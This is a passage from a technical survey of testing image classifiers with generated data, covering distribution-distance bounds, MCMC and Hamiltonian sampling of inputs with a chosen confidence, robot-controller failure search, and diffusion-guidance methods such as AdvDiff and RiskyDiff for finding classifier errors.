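The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the shares, or (8 + 2 + 5 + 5) / 2 = 10 percentage points. The classifier's error rate is 6.2% on the target and 2.9% on the generated digits, mostly because the generator never produces broken strokes. This gap of 3.3 points is within the 10-point bound. A tester who knows only the 2.9% and the distance can conclude only that the target error is between 0% and 12.9%. A classifier that fails on all thick and broken strokes and nothing else would reach the bound, with an error rate of 20% on the target and 10% on the generated digits.

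The bound is much weaker for inputs found by searching for high confidence. If the classifier gives the requested confidence on 5% of inputs, a total variation distance of only 0.05 allows it to be wrong on all of those inputs in the target distribution and on none of them in the generated data. A generator good enough to estimate overall accuracy may therefore be useless for estimating how often confident answers are wrong.

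Nobody can compute d_TV directly for images, but Kua and Song use the inequality to get a lower bound on it. A classifier's error rates on real and generated images can differ by at most d_TV, so d_TV must be at least as large as any gap between them. For each generator, they took 36 classifiers, measured their errors on the real test set and on about 5,000 newly generated images, and kept the largest gap. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the largest gap was 0.77 for the VAE, 0.10 for DDPM, 0.06 for flow matching and 0.03 for VP-SDE.

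Ranking the generators by gap does not always give the same order as ranking them by FID. On MNIST, the VAE had by far the worst FID of the four generators, but its gap was 0.03, smaller than DDPM's 0.13. When Kua and Song retrained the generators on a fifth of the MNIST images, with proportionally fewer training updates, DDPM's gap rose to 0.72, while the VAE's rose only to 0.06. When target data is scarce, the more modern type of generator may not be the safer choice.

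A small gap doesn't prove that the distance is small. In DermaMNIST, a collection of skin images, two thirds of the real images belong to one class, but Kua and Song generated equal numbers from all seven. This mismatch in class proportions alone puts the distance above 0.5, yet the measured gaps were 0.21 to 0.40. A two-sample test also gives a lower bound on the distance. If a discriminator has accuracy a on equal numbers of real and generated inputs, d_TV is at least 2a − 1, so an accuracy of 60% implies a distance of at least 0.2.

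For testing, the gap between accuracy on real and synthetic data, measured for classifiers similar to the one under test, is probably more informative than the distance itself. A gap in either direction matters. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) also takes models trained on real data and tests them on synthetic data, and it does not treat higher accuracy on the synthetic data as a sign of better quality. Higher accuracy may simply mean that the generator leaves out the hard cases.

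All of these checks require real inputs from the target, and comparing error rates requires labels too. If the target is a situation that has never occurred, the tester can check the generator only on the closest situation for which real data exist.

### Small subgroups and simulated shifts

3S Testing, van Breugel and colleagues' method for enlarging small test sets, uses CTGAN, a GAN for tables, as its generator. CTGAN can produce rows with chosen values in some columns, such as rows for older patients of a given ethnicity.

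To check the estimates, van Breugel and colleagues held back a much larger real dataset and treated the accuracy on it as the truth. They used five medical and financial datasets. For small groups defined by two features at once, such as young women, the average error of the accuracy estimate was 11.9 percentage points with generated data and 20.3 with the real test set alone. This is a substantial improvement, but an average error of 12 points is still poor. The real test set is unbiased, but estimates from a handful of rows are very noisy. Using generated data reduces this noise but introduces some bias.

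To simulate a shift, the tester changes the distribution of some columns x_c and has the generator fill in the rest:

p_shifted(x) = p_new(x_c) · p(x_rest | x_c)

This assumes that the relation between the chosen columns and the others, including the label, stays the same. In one experiment, van Breugel and colleagues trained seven types of classifier and a generator on American cancer records, then predicted the classifiers' accuracy on British ones. The only British information they used for the prediction was the distribution of some features. The average error was 0.023. Using the accuracy on American test data as the estimate gave an error of 0.258, and resampling the American data to match the British features gave 0.180. ATC was given all the unlabelled British records and had an error of 0.249, perhaps because it relies on confidence scores that are less suitable for the non-neural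 classifiers in this test. The generated data also ranked the classifiers correctly, though resampling predicted the accuracy of one of the seven better (an error of 0.028 against 0.051).

These are tables with named columns, so a tester can specify a shift in age or sex exactly. Images have no explicit variables for most of what changes between hospitals or cameras, so the results don't apply directly to images.

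### Agreement with real test sets

Newer evidence on images is mixed. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, tested 24 face recognition models on 12 synthetic datasets and 7 real benchmarks. They scored each synthetic dataset on how well it reproduced the real benchmarks' rankings of the models, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The two best datasets, MorphFace and Vec2Face, averaged 0.87, close to the agreement among the real benchmarks. The worst, ControlFace10k, averaged −0.52, although its makers designed it for evaluation.

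Accuracy on MorphFace and Vec2Face differed from accuracy on real benchmarks by about 0.03 on average. The average difference was 0.24 for the strictest measure, the share of genuine matches that a system rejects when its threshold allows no false matches. That measure depends on a few extreme pairs of faces, and it also varies more between real benchmarks than other measures do. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that a low FID was necessary but not sufficient for a good benchmark. CemiFace had lower FIDs than Vec2Face against every real dataset they compared, but it reproduced the rankings less well, at 0.65. Borsukiewicz and colleagues could identify the two good datasets only by comparing all twelve with real faces.

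Zhi and colleagues report one success and one failure with drone images. In the road-debris test, they compared four systems on 76 real and 200 synthetic images, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms. All four scored 0.076 to 0.205 lower on the synthetic images, but their order stayed the same. The best system, Gemini 3.5 Flash, ranked first in all 10,000 random resamplings of each test set, although the order of the other three was uncertain. The errors changed considerably, with one system going from about 2 false alarms per image on the real set to 10 on the synthetic set.

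In the other test, four traffic detectors all scored higher on 446 synthetic images than on 1,610 real ones. Faster R-CNN ranked first on the real images but last on the synthetic ones, which reversed three of the six pairwise comparisons. The detectors' scores on the real images were within 2.2 points of each other on a 100-point scale, so their true order is somewhat uncertain, but on the synthetic images the top detector led Faster R-CNN by almost 13 points.

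Zhi and colleagues also compared this synthetic collection with real images of the same kinds of scene. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real illegal-parking images and in none of the synthetic ones. In three of the five kinds of scene, at most about 1% of synthetic objects were as small as the smallest quarter of real objects. Zhi and colleagues don't claim that these differences caused the change in ranking. But a tester can count objects and measure their sizes before running any classifier, and a missing class of object is much easier to interpret than a high FID.

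## Sampling inputs that get a chosen confidence

A tester could draw inputs from the generator, run the classifier on each and keep the confident errors. If one draw in 10,000 is a confident error, finding 500 takes about five million draws. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes the same problem for robots and vehicles, which are designed to fail rarely, so random testing may need an enormous number of runs. How much this matters depends on how long each draw takes. A small GAN can probably produce five million digits in an hour or so, but at the 3.75 seconds per scene that Booth and colleagues needed for CLEVR, five million scenes would take 217 days.

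Booth and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead. An MCMC sampler builds a chain of inputs by repeatedly proposing a change to the current input and accepting or rejecting that change, so that in the long run inputs appear in the chain in proportion to a chosen probability. Once the chain reaches inputs with the requested confidence, it mostly stays among them.

### The posterior and its relaxation

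The distribution that Booth and colleagues want to sample is

p(x | f(x) = p) ∝ p(x) · p(f(x) = p | x)

The p in "f(x) = p" is the list of requested confidences, one for each class. Elsewhere p means probability, and p(x) is the probability of the input under the distribution chosen for the test, in practice p_gen. The last factor is 1 if the classifier returns exactly the requested confidences and 0 otherwise. The result is the generator distribution restricted to inputs with those confidences, so typical inputs still come up more often than unusual ones. Changing the pixels of an arbitrary photograph until the classifier gives the requested confidences would also produce a match, but usually one that nobody would encounter.

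MCMC can't sample this distribution directly. The inputs with exactly the requested confidences usually form a set of zero volume, so a random change almost never lands on it. The probability is zero everywhere else, so there is no slope to guide the sampler. Some requests also have no solution. For example, softmax never returns exactly 1. Booth and colleagues' digit generators have latent vectors of only five numbers, while specifying ten confidences that sum to one imposes nine conditions, which five numbers generally can't satisfy.

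They therefore relax the condition. For each class i they introduce a noisy copy of the confidence,

u_i ~ N(f(x)_i, σ²),

and set u, rather than f(x), to the requested confidence u*. This gives

p(x | u = u*) ∝ p(x) · exp(−Σ_i (u*_i − f(x)_i)² / (2σ²))

Booth and colleagues use σ = 0.05 throughout. Suppose we want confidence 1 in a single class. An input with confidence 0.9 has a weight of exp(−0.1² / (2 · 0.05²)) = exp(−2), or about 0.135, compared with 1 for a perfect match. The weight falls to about 0.0003 at confidence 0.8 and about 10^−22 at 0.5.

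Because the weight multiplies p(x), common inputs that nearly match the chosen confidence can outnumber rare inputs that match it exactly. If a generator produces images with confidence near 0.9 a hundred times as often as images with confidence near 1, the sample will contain 13 or 14 images near 0.9 for each image near 1. A smaller σ reduces this effect but makes the distribution harder to sample. With a very large σ, the method becomes ordinary sampling from p(x).

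For a classifier with many classes, matching the whole list of confidences is unnecessarily strict. Booth and colleagues use shorter forms for the two most useful requests. For "confident in class i", one number is enough:

u ~ N(f(x)_i, σ²), with u* = 1

For "split between classes i and j", they use two:

u_1 ~ N(|f(x)_i − f(x)_j|, σ_1²), with u_1* = 0

u_2 ~ N(min(f(x)_i, f(x)_j) − max over other classes k of f(x)_k, σ_2²), with u_2* = 0.5

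The first condition makes the two confidences equal, but an image that gets 0.1 for each of ten digits would also meet it. The second condition rules out such images by requiring the lower of the two confidences to exceed every other class's confidence by 0.5, which is possible only if both are 0.5 and the rest are zero.

With a renderer or a learned generator, the sampler works on the latent vector z and not on the image:

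p(z | u = u*) ∝ p(z) · p(u = u* | z), where x = g(z)

This avoids calculating the probability of an image, which is impossible for a GAN. *Outsourced Diffusion Sampling* (Venkatraman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) proves that passing such samples of z through the generator g gives images with the correct distribution, even if g is not smooth and several latent vectors produce the same image.

When the generator is differentiable, an alternative to relaxation is the constrained sampler described in *Asymptotically exact inference in differentiable generative models* (Graham, 2016). The sampler moves along the surface of latent vectors whose outputs match a condition exactly. It could work for a target such as a confidence of exactly 0.7 for class i, but not for a confidence of 1, because no such surface exists there.

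### Random-walk Metropolis

CLEVR's renderer is not differentiable, so Booth and colleagues use random-walk Metropolis, which needs only the ability to render a scene and classify it:

1. Start from a random scene description z and calculate its relaxed posterior probability, up to a constant.
2. Propose a slightly different description z′. Continuous values, such as an object's position, receive a small random change. Discrete values, such as its colour, receive a random choice that favours the current value.
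3. Render and classify z′, and calculate r = [p(z′ | u*) · q(z | z′)] / [p(z | u*) · q(z′ | z)], where q(z′ | z) is the probability of proposing z′ from z.
4. Move to z′ with probability min(1, r). Otherwise stay at z and record it again.

Suppose that all scenes are equally likely, proposals are symmetric and the requested confidence is 1. A change that raises the confidence from 0.85 to 0.90 gives r = exp(2.5), so the sampler always accepts it. The reverse change gives r = exp(−2.5), so the sampler accepts it about 8% of the time. Accepting some moves to lower confidence lets the chain leave one good scene and find others. The repeated records also matter because the share of the chain spent at each scene represents that scene's probability.

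*RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020), a version of the method for robot controllers, adds two common refinements. The tester can discard the first part of the chain, which still depends on the starting point, and then keep only, for example, every tenth sample, because neighbouring samples are similar.

Each proposal requires a new rendering, even if the sampler rejects it. Booth and colleagues stopped after 500 samples, except for one difficult request, for which they drew 1,500. They decided when to stop based on observed performance and the computation required, and they describe choosing a stopping point as an open problem.

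### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Trained generators and classifiers are usually differentiable, so the tester can calculate how a small change in each latent coordinate affects the confidence. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses these slopes to make longer moves. It treats z as the position of a ball rolling without friction over a landscape, whose height is minus the logarithm of the relaxed posterior. For a standard bell-curve latent distribution, σ = 0.05 and a request for confidence 1 in class i, the height is

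U(z) = ‖z‖² / 2 + 200 · (1 − f(g(z))_i)²

The first term keeps z among the values that the generator normally receives, and the second penalises low confidence. A step of HMC goes as follows:

1. Draw a random momentum r, with each coordinate from N(0, 1).
2. Subtract (ε/2)∇U(z) from r, add εr to z, then subtract (ε/2)∇U(z) from r again, using the slope at the new position. Repeat this many times with a small ε.
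3. Accept the final position with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), where H = U(z) + ‖r‖² / 2 is the total energy. Otherwise record the old position again.

A real ball would conserve its energy, so the sampler would accept every move. The simulation's finite steps introduce small errors, which the last stage corrects. Booth and colleagues use a variant called the No-U-Turn sampler, which ends each path when it starts to double back, so the tester doesn't have to choose the path's length.

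One HMC step requires many passes through the generator and classifier, and took 1.18 seconds for MNIST and 1.96 seconds for Fashion-MNIST. Booth and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each, which took about 39 and 65 minutes on a single NVIDIA GeForce 1080, now an old graphics card. Even so, it isn't obvious that HMC beats plain sampling for such small images unless the requested behaviour is very rare.

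### Flat regions and missed modes

The relaxed posterior is positive everywhere that p(z) is, but it can still be almost flat. With softmax, the slope of the confidence in class i is

∇f_i = f_i · (∇s_i − Σ_k f_k ∇s_k),

where s_k is the score for class k. If the classifier gives the requested class a confidence of one in a million, the slope is also reduced by a factor of about a million. The chain then moves as though it were sampling from the generator without any request, until it happens on an image with appreciable confidence.

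A tester can avoid this by using a power of the confidence, such as f_i^20, as the weight. This weight is 0.12 at confidence 0.9 and about one in a million at 0.5, so it still strongly favours confident predictions. The gradient of its logarithm is 20 · (∇s_i − Σ_k f_k ∇s_k), which does not vanish when f_i is small. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) uses HMC to search for failures of autonomous systems, and smooths the gradients for safe trajectories, where a similar problem occurs.

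Even a chain that finds suitable images may find only one kind. Suppose that a classifier confidently labels some 6s and some 9s as 4s, but every path between the two groups passes through images with a confidence in "4" of at most 0.5. The groups are then separate modes, or regions of high probability, and the barrier between them in the HMC landscape is 200 · 0.5² = 50 units high. With a five-dimensional latent vector, the random momentum supplies 2.5 units of energy on average, and more than 50 less than once in 10^19 draws. If the confidence falls only to 0.8 between the groups, the barrier is 8 units high and the momentum exceeds it about once in 150 draws.

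*Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (Gabrié, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of samplers that make local moves, which cross a barrier exponentially less often as it gets higher. A standard remedy is tempering, which samples a series of distributions from one that is easy to sample to the one of interest. Here the tester could start with a large σ and gradually reduce it, as Booth and colleagues suggest. With σ = 0.2, the barrier at confidence 0.5 is only about 3 units high. Parallel tempering runs chains at several values of σ at once and periodically proposes to swap their positions, so a chain with a small σ can reach a new mode by swapping with one that has a large σ.

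### Checking the chains

To detect missed modes, a tester can run several chains from different starting points and compare them. *A practical guide to pseudo-marginal methods for computational inference in systems biology* (2019) gives the formulas for the two usual diagnostics:

R̂ = √(V / W)

S_eff = (number of chains × samples per chain) / τ, with τ = 1 + 2 Σ_ℓ ρ_ℓ

W is the average variance within a chain, V is an estimate of the total variance, including differences between chains, and ρ_ℓ is the correlation between samples ℓ steps apart. If the chains have settled on the same distribution, R̂ is close to 1. Suppose one chain has settled on 6s and another on 9s, and in some latent coordinate their averages are −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Then W is 0.25, V is about 8.25 and R̂ is about 5.7, which is far above 1 and shows that the chains have settled on different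 distributions.

S_eff is the effective sample size. Here it accounts for correlation between neighbouring samples rather than for unequal weights. If the correlation falls by 10% with each step, τ is 19, so 2,000 samples from one chain are equivalent to about 105 independent ones, and 500 samples to about 26.

Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, show that the traditional R̂ can miss a failure to converge when the distribution has heavy tails or when the chains have different variances. They replace the sampled values with their ranks before comparing chains, and recommend plotting each chain's ranks instead of the usual plot of values over time.

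Neither version of R̂ can reveal a mode that no chain has visited, so it helps to start the chains far apart, for instance from the most promising of 100,000 plain draws. The tester should calculate the diagnostics for the latent coordinates as well as the confidence, because two chains that have found entirely different mistakes may both have a steady confidence of 0.97.

### Samplers that use generative models

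Several newer samplers use a second generative model, or the denoising steps of a diffusion model, to make larger moves or to work in latent spaces too large for Booth and colleagues' method. Some of the best evidence that they work comes from outside classifier testing.

One approach is to train a normalizing flow, an invertible network whose output probabilities are easy to calculate, to imitate the distribution of interest. The flow proposes entirely new points, which can be in different modes, and the usual accept-or-reject step corrects its errors. However, small errors in each dimension multiply, so the acceptance rate falls quickly as dimensions are added. Gabrié puts the practical limit between a hundred and a few thousand dimensions. Running a local sampler in the flow's latent space works better in high dimensions but has trouble moving between modes. Some methods alternate between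 local moves and flow proposals.

Venkatraman and colleagues train a diffusion model to produce latent vectors with the required distribution directly, which needs no gradients from the generator or the classifier. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a GAN and a flow-matching model, requesting each class in turn and weighting by the classifier's probability for that class. With the flow-matching model, HMC achieved a higher average log probability for the requested class than the trained sampler (−2.80 against −3.35), but its images were less like real images of that class (FID 46.7 against 34.3). The results with the GAN followed the same pattern. An average of −2.80 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 6%, so this experiment provides little evidence about searches for near-certain predictions.

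On the harder task of generating faces to match a written description, the trained sampler scored much better than HMC, which sometimes got stuck among poor matches. But the trained sampler's faces were less varied, which is a drawback for testing because finding several kinds of error is more useful than finding many examples of one kind.

If the generator is itself a diffusion model, the tester can use it to make the proposals. In the "diffusion waltz" of Takao, Bellchambers and colleagues (2026), in *Noise, Denoise, Correct*, each step adds some noise to the current sample, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and accepts the result x′ with probability

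min(1, L(x′) / L(x))

L measures how well a sample meets the condition. For a classifier, L could be exp(−(1 − f(x)_i)² / (2σ²)). The sampler does not need gradients, and it does not need to calculate p(x) because adding and removing noise already produces samples in proportion to p(x) if the denoiser is perfect.

Takao and colleagues tested the method by using it to recover the initial state of a fluid from noisy measurements. In the basic version, many chains got stuck early. A second version adds noise and nudges each chain towards the measurements, using differences among parallel chains to choose the direction. This reduced the relative error from 0.45 to 0.09 in the easiest setting and from 0.82 to 0.44 in one of the hardest. But once the chains had converged, the sampler accepted only 10 to 20% of proposals when the measurements were noisy and under 5% when they were precise. Precise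 measurements correspond to a small σ, so a search for high confidence might have similarly low acceptance rates.

Learned samplers have also done well at finding failures of simulated vehicles. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared failures sampled from a diffusion model with those found in a large number of random simulations. The diffusion model's coverage was 0.80 and its density was 0.89, compared with a density of 0.64 for the cross-entropy method, an older technique that produced too many unlikely failures. The failures the diffusion model missed involved a very rare kind of abnormal steering after a collision, and a tester may care most about such rare cases.

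### Requested and obtained confidence

Booth and colleagues first checked whether their samples had the requested confidence. All the requests below were for confidence 1, and each average is over ten runs. "Excluded" marks the class-exclusion tests, in which every match counts as a confident error.

| Request | Average confidence obtained |
|---|---|
| MNIST, any digit | 0.998 to 0.999 |
| Fashion-MNIST, any class | 0.983 to 0.999 |
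| CLEVR, five spheres | 0.943 |
| CLEVR, two blue spheres | 0.892 |
| MNIST, excluded digit | 0.953 to 0.990 |
| Fashion-MNIST, excluded class other than trousers | 0.886 to 0.971 |
| CLEVR, excluded: one cylinder | 0.972 |
| CLEVR, excluded: one cube | 0.929 |
| CLEVR, excluded: one sphere | 0.843 |
| CLEVR, excluded: two cylinders | 0.545 |

Most of these values are close to the requested confidence. The values for excluded digits are slightly lower, as expected if near-matches are much more common than exact ones. Sampling for trousers failed completely when the generator was trained without trousers.

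The two-cylinder request partly failed. At a confidence of 0.545, the weight is about 10^−18. A converged chain would spend almost no time there unless higher-weight scenes were extraordinarily rare, so the chains had probably not converged. They still produced some usable examples, which is enough if the tester only wants to see what such an error looks like.

The sampler matched intermediate confidences fairly well. When Booth and colleagues asked for 0.6 on "8" and 0.4 on "9", the averages were 0.58 and 0.37. Near the ends of the scale, predictions were more certain than requested, and asking for 0.1 and 0.9 gave 0.03 and 0.94. In a series of images running from T-shirt to trousers, two legs were visible even when the confidence in trousers was only 0.1, which suggests that legs alone are not enough for the classifier to predict trousers.

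Class exclusion produced many plausible confident errors. Most of the Fashion-MNIST errors confused similar classes, such as sneakers and ankle boots, but the classifier also mistook chunky shoes for bags. The CLEVR classifier was 93.5% confident that a scene of three cylinders and two spheres contained one cube. Booth and colleagues removed each object in turn and found that removing a shiny red cylinder had the largest effect, lowering the confidence to 29.0%.

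A close match between requested and obtained confidence shows that the sampler found inputs with the right confidence, but it doesn't show that the sampler found every kind of such input. For example, a chain that returned the same misclassified shoe 2,000 times would score perfectly on this check. Booth and colleagues leave estimating coverage to future work.

### Comparison with the test set

Booth and colleagues compared their samples with the images a tester could find by searching the ordinary test sets. They counted an image as ambiguous if the classifier gave each of two classes a confidence between 0.4 and 0.6. The MNIST test set contained only the 12 such images mentioned earlier, while sampling from a VAE found examples for 38 of the 45 pairs of classes. The Fashion-MNIST test set contained 162, covering 12 pairs, while sampling found examples for 28 pairs.

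The comparison favours the sampler in two ways. Running 2,000 steps for each of 45 pairs gives 90,000 samples and takes about 30 hours, while classifying a test set takes seconds. The VAE's blurry images are also more likely to be ambiguous than real ones. A fairer baseline would have been an equal number of plain draws from the same VAE, which would separate the effect of MCMC from that of the generator.

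Booth and colleagues attributed 60 of the 84 apparent confident errors in the MNIST test set to wrong labels. They checked 93 of the 802 apparent errors in Fashion-MNIST and found that roughly half had wrong labels, though they give the count as 42 in one place and 52 in another.

The MNIST figure conflicts with a more careful study of labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to select the 100 MNIST test images most likely to have wrong labels and showed each to five people. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three people agreed with it, and found only 15 wrong labels. The algorithm may have missed some errors, and Booth and colleagues may have been readier to reject a label on a badly written digit. But if there are only 15 wrong labels, at least 69 of the 84 images are real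 confident errors, almost three times as many as Booth and colleagues counted. That would make the test set a considerably better source of confident errors than their comparison suggests.

### The control experiment and empty results

A search that finds nothing may mean that the classifier rarely gives the chosen confidence, or that the sampler has failed. Booth and colleagues faced this question when their searches for ambiguous digits rarely succeeded with a GAN. Either the GAN's latent space was too difficult for HMC to sample, or the classifier was seldom undecided about the GAN's sharper images.

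To find out, they trained another classifier to split its predictions between two digits. For an image of a 0, the training target was a probability of 0.5 each for "0" and "1". For a 1, it was 0.5 each for "1" and "2", and so on up to 9, which they paired with 0. They then used the same GAN to search for images that this classifier would split between the two digits in each pair, and all ten searches succeeded. They concluded that the sampler could work with the GAN, and that the original classifier rarely makes ambiguous predictions on sharp, realistic images.

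The control rules out a general failure of the sampler, but its targets were very easy to find. Almost any 0 should give the requested split between "0" and "1", so about one in ten plain draws would qualify. For an ordinary classifier, the ambiguous images may occupy only a thin layer between two digits. The GAN must be able to produce such images, because the confidences change continuously with z and two classes tie wherever the predicted class changes. But the control doesn't show that HMC would find them if they made up one in 10,000 draws.

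A harder control would use a small target of known size. The tester could alter the classifier so that its confidence rises smoothly to 1 around a chosen latent vector, adjust the size of this high-confidence region until one in 10,000 plain draws lands in it, and measure how often the sampler finds it.

Searches for ambiguous CLEVR scenes also failed. Booth and colleagues infer from this that the classifier, which is only about 60% accurate, is overconfident. That is plausible, but the control offers little support for it because it used HMC on a GAN, while the CLEVR searches used random-walk Metropolis with 500 samples.

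Plain sampling can bound how often a requested behaviour occurs even when it finds no examples. If none of n independent draws from p_gen has the behaviour, its rate under p_gen is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, since (1 − 3/n)^n is approximately 0.05. With 30,000 draws, that is one in 10,000. An MCMC run that finds no examples gives no such bound, because the chain may never have reached the right region. A successful run gives no error rate either, since the sampler deliberately favours inputs with that behaviour. Booth and colleagues warn that a search which exposes no bad behaviour may lead people to trust a classifier too much.

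### Robot controllers and extreme values

Zhou and colleagues apply the same kind of inference to robots. They replace the latent vector with a task, such as a layout of obstacles, and the confidence with a measurement b of the robot's behaviour, such as how far its path departs from a straight line. In "matching" mode, the tester chooses a particular value of b, much as they would choose a confidence for a classifier.

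They choose σ differently from Booth and colleagues. The tester first runs the robot on ordinary random tasks, then sets σ so that a chosen share α of the results lies within √3σ of the requested value. (A uniform distribution with standard deviation σ extends √3σ to each side of its mean.) With α = 0.05, the samples resemble roughly the 5% of ordinary tasks that come closest to the request, whatever the units of b. Using the same √3σ range, σ = 0.05 and a requested confidence of 1 correspond to accepting confidences above about 0.91. The share of ordinary inputs above that level differs greatly between classes, so a fixed σ makes some requests much harder to meet than others.

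RoCUS also has a "maximal" mode for behaviour with no natural upper limit, such as jerkiness. It converts b to

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − mean of b) / standard deviation of b))

and requests β = 1. An average task has β = 0.5, a task two standard deviations above average has 0.88, and one three standard deviations above has 0.95. Reversing the sign of b makes the sampler look for unusually low values.

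In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues looked for obstacle layouts that allow a nearly straight path. For one of three controllers, the average deviation fell from 0.256 on ordinary tasks to 0.084 on the sampled ones. For another, trained to imitate demonstrations, it fell only from 0.378 to 0.301, but the samples showed that this controller mostly went around obstacles on the left. Independent restarts of the sampler gave the same result, so a stuck chain was not the cause. In a second experiment, a robot arm's most successful reaches were all to the left of a divider on a table. Increasing the clearance around the divider greatly improved the controller and removed the asymmetry.

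Zhou and colleagues also tried the simpler method of running many random tasks and keeping the most extreme results. With more runs, the results they kept became more extreme but also more alike. A tester who keeps only a classifier's most confident errors may likewise end up with many versions of one mistake.

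## Steering diffusion models towards a classifier's errors

A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, compared with five latent numbers for Booth and colleagues' digits, and an MCMC chain would need at least one complete run of the diffusion model for every proposal. It takes less computation to use the tested classifier's gradient during denoising, pushing each step towards an image that the classifier gets wrong. This applies classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) used in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* to produce better pictures of a requested class.

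### The guidance formula

Let x_t be the image with t denoising steps left, so that x_T is pure noise and x_0 is the finished image. At each step the network predicts a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ from x_t, and the sampler draws x_{t−1} from N(μ, Σ). If the finished image should belong to class y, the sampler ought to draw from

p(x_{t−1} | x_t, y) ∝ p(x_{t−1} | x_t) · p(y | x_{t−1})

Doing this exactly is usually intractable. Dhariwal and Nichol approximate log p(y | x) near μ by a straight line with slope g = ∇ log p(y | x). Multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of a linear function only moves the curve, so the step becomes

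x_{t−1} ~ N(μ + sΣg, Σ)

The derivation gives a guidance scale s of 1, but users can raise it to strengthen the guidance. Suppose x is a single number, the noise in a step has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the slope is 5. With s = 1, the mean moves by 0.05, or half a standard deviation. With s = 10, it moves by five standard deviations, to values the unguided model would almost never produce.

To find errors, the tester sets y to a wrong class or lowers the classifier's probability for the right one. The formula needs a classifier that works on noisy images. Dhariwal and Nichol trained one for this purpose, but a classifier under test has normally been trained on clean images. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, give it the noisy images anyway and report that guidance therefore has little effect in the early steps. Another option is to estimate the finished image from the noisy one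 and classify the estimate. But the estimate is roughly an average of all the images that the noisy one might become, and the classifier's output for that average can differ from the average of its outputs for those images.

### What guided samples represent

With a guidance scale of s = 1, the samples follow the distribution proportional to p(x) · p(y | x) if neither network makes errors and the classifier gives the right probabilities for noisy images. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that larger scales do not give samples from the distribution proportional to p(x) · p(y | x)^s. To sample from that distribution, the sampler needs its slope after noise has blurred it, at each noise level. The guidance formula blurs p(x) and p(y | x) first and raises the blurred p(y | x) to the power s afterwards, which gives a different slope.

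A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Let the inputs be single numbers from N(0, 1), and let the probability of the requested answer be exp(−x²/2). The desired distribution is then a bell curve with variance 1/(1 + s). After adding noise of variance τ, all inputs together follow N(0, 1 + τ) and those with the requested answer follow N(0, ½ + τ), so the slope that guidance uses is

−x · [s / (½ + τ) − (s − 1) / (1 + τ)]

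The deterministic version of the sampler follows dx/dτ = −½ · slope from a very large τ down to zero. Solving this equation gives a final variance of (½)^s.

| Guidance scale | Desired standard deviation | Standard deviation under guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

At s = 10 the guided samples are nearly identical, although the distribution they supposedly come from still has a reasonable spread.

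Chidambaram and colleagues also analyse two classes that occupy separate intervals. Every point in an interval has probability 1 of belonging to its class, so raising that probability to a power changes nothing and the desired distribution is the same for every s. Guided samples still concentrate at the end of the interval farthest from the other class. A search for errors may similarly over-represent extreme errors and miss milder ones that are much more common. The same paper proves that a large enough guidance scale can move samples outside the support of the data, however small the diffusion model's own errors are.

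*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a similar departure from the desired distribution, at every positive guidance strength, for models that fill in masked symbols instead of removing noise. *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (2025) gives a more favourable result, proving that guidance lowers the average of 1/p(y | x). An image with probability 0.01 contributes 100 to this average and one with probability 0.5 contributes 2, so lowering the average mainly requires reducing the number of very poor matches. Guidance is therefore a reasonable way to find examples, but many different distributions would satisfy the same guarantee.

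### From AdvDiffuser to RiskyDiff

The first methods of this kind came from research on adversarial attacks. *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) alters the image after each denoising step to raise the classifier's loss, keeping the change smaller than the noise at that step. Later denoising then removes most visible traces of the change. *AdvDiff* uses the guidance formula with a chosen wrong class. It also repeats the whole generation (five times on ImageNet) and adjusts the starting noise after each attempt according to the classifier's response to the finished image.

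Neither method does much to keep the image in its intended class, beyond giving the diffusion model a class label. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) shows an AdvDiffuser image that was meant to be a cat but looks more like a tiger. If the classifier labels it a tiger, the test counts a reasonable label as an error.

Their own method, RiskyDiff, uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and text into lists of numbers (embeddings), with similar lists for a picture and a matching caption. The generator is Stable-unCLIP, a diffusion model that accepts both a text embedding and an image embedding as instructions. To produce an image of class y that the classifier f gets wrong, RiskyDiff works as follows:

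1. Calculate the CLIP embeddings of the validation images of class y, and draw a new embedding c from a bell curve with the same mean and the same variance in each coordinate.
2. Give c to an error predictor, a small network trained on validation images to predict from an embedding whether f will be wrong. Redraw c until the predictor expects an error.
3. Start from noise. At each step, use the diffusion model's noise prediction ε to estimate the finished image x̂.
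4. Calculate the score S = ℓ(f(x̂), y) + λ · h(x̂) · t, where ℓ is the classifier's loss, h(x̂) is the CLIP embedding of the estimated image and t is the embedding of the class name.
5. Replace ε with ε − s · √(1 − ᾱ) · ∇S / ‖∇S‖, where 1 − ᾱ is the share of noise at this step, and use the result to produce the next, cleaner image.

The first term of S rewards mistakes, and the second (the conformity term) rewards resemblance to the class name. Dividing by ‖∇S‖ gives every push the same length, apart from the noise factor, so λ affects only the push's direction.

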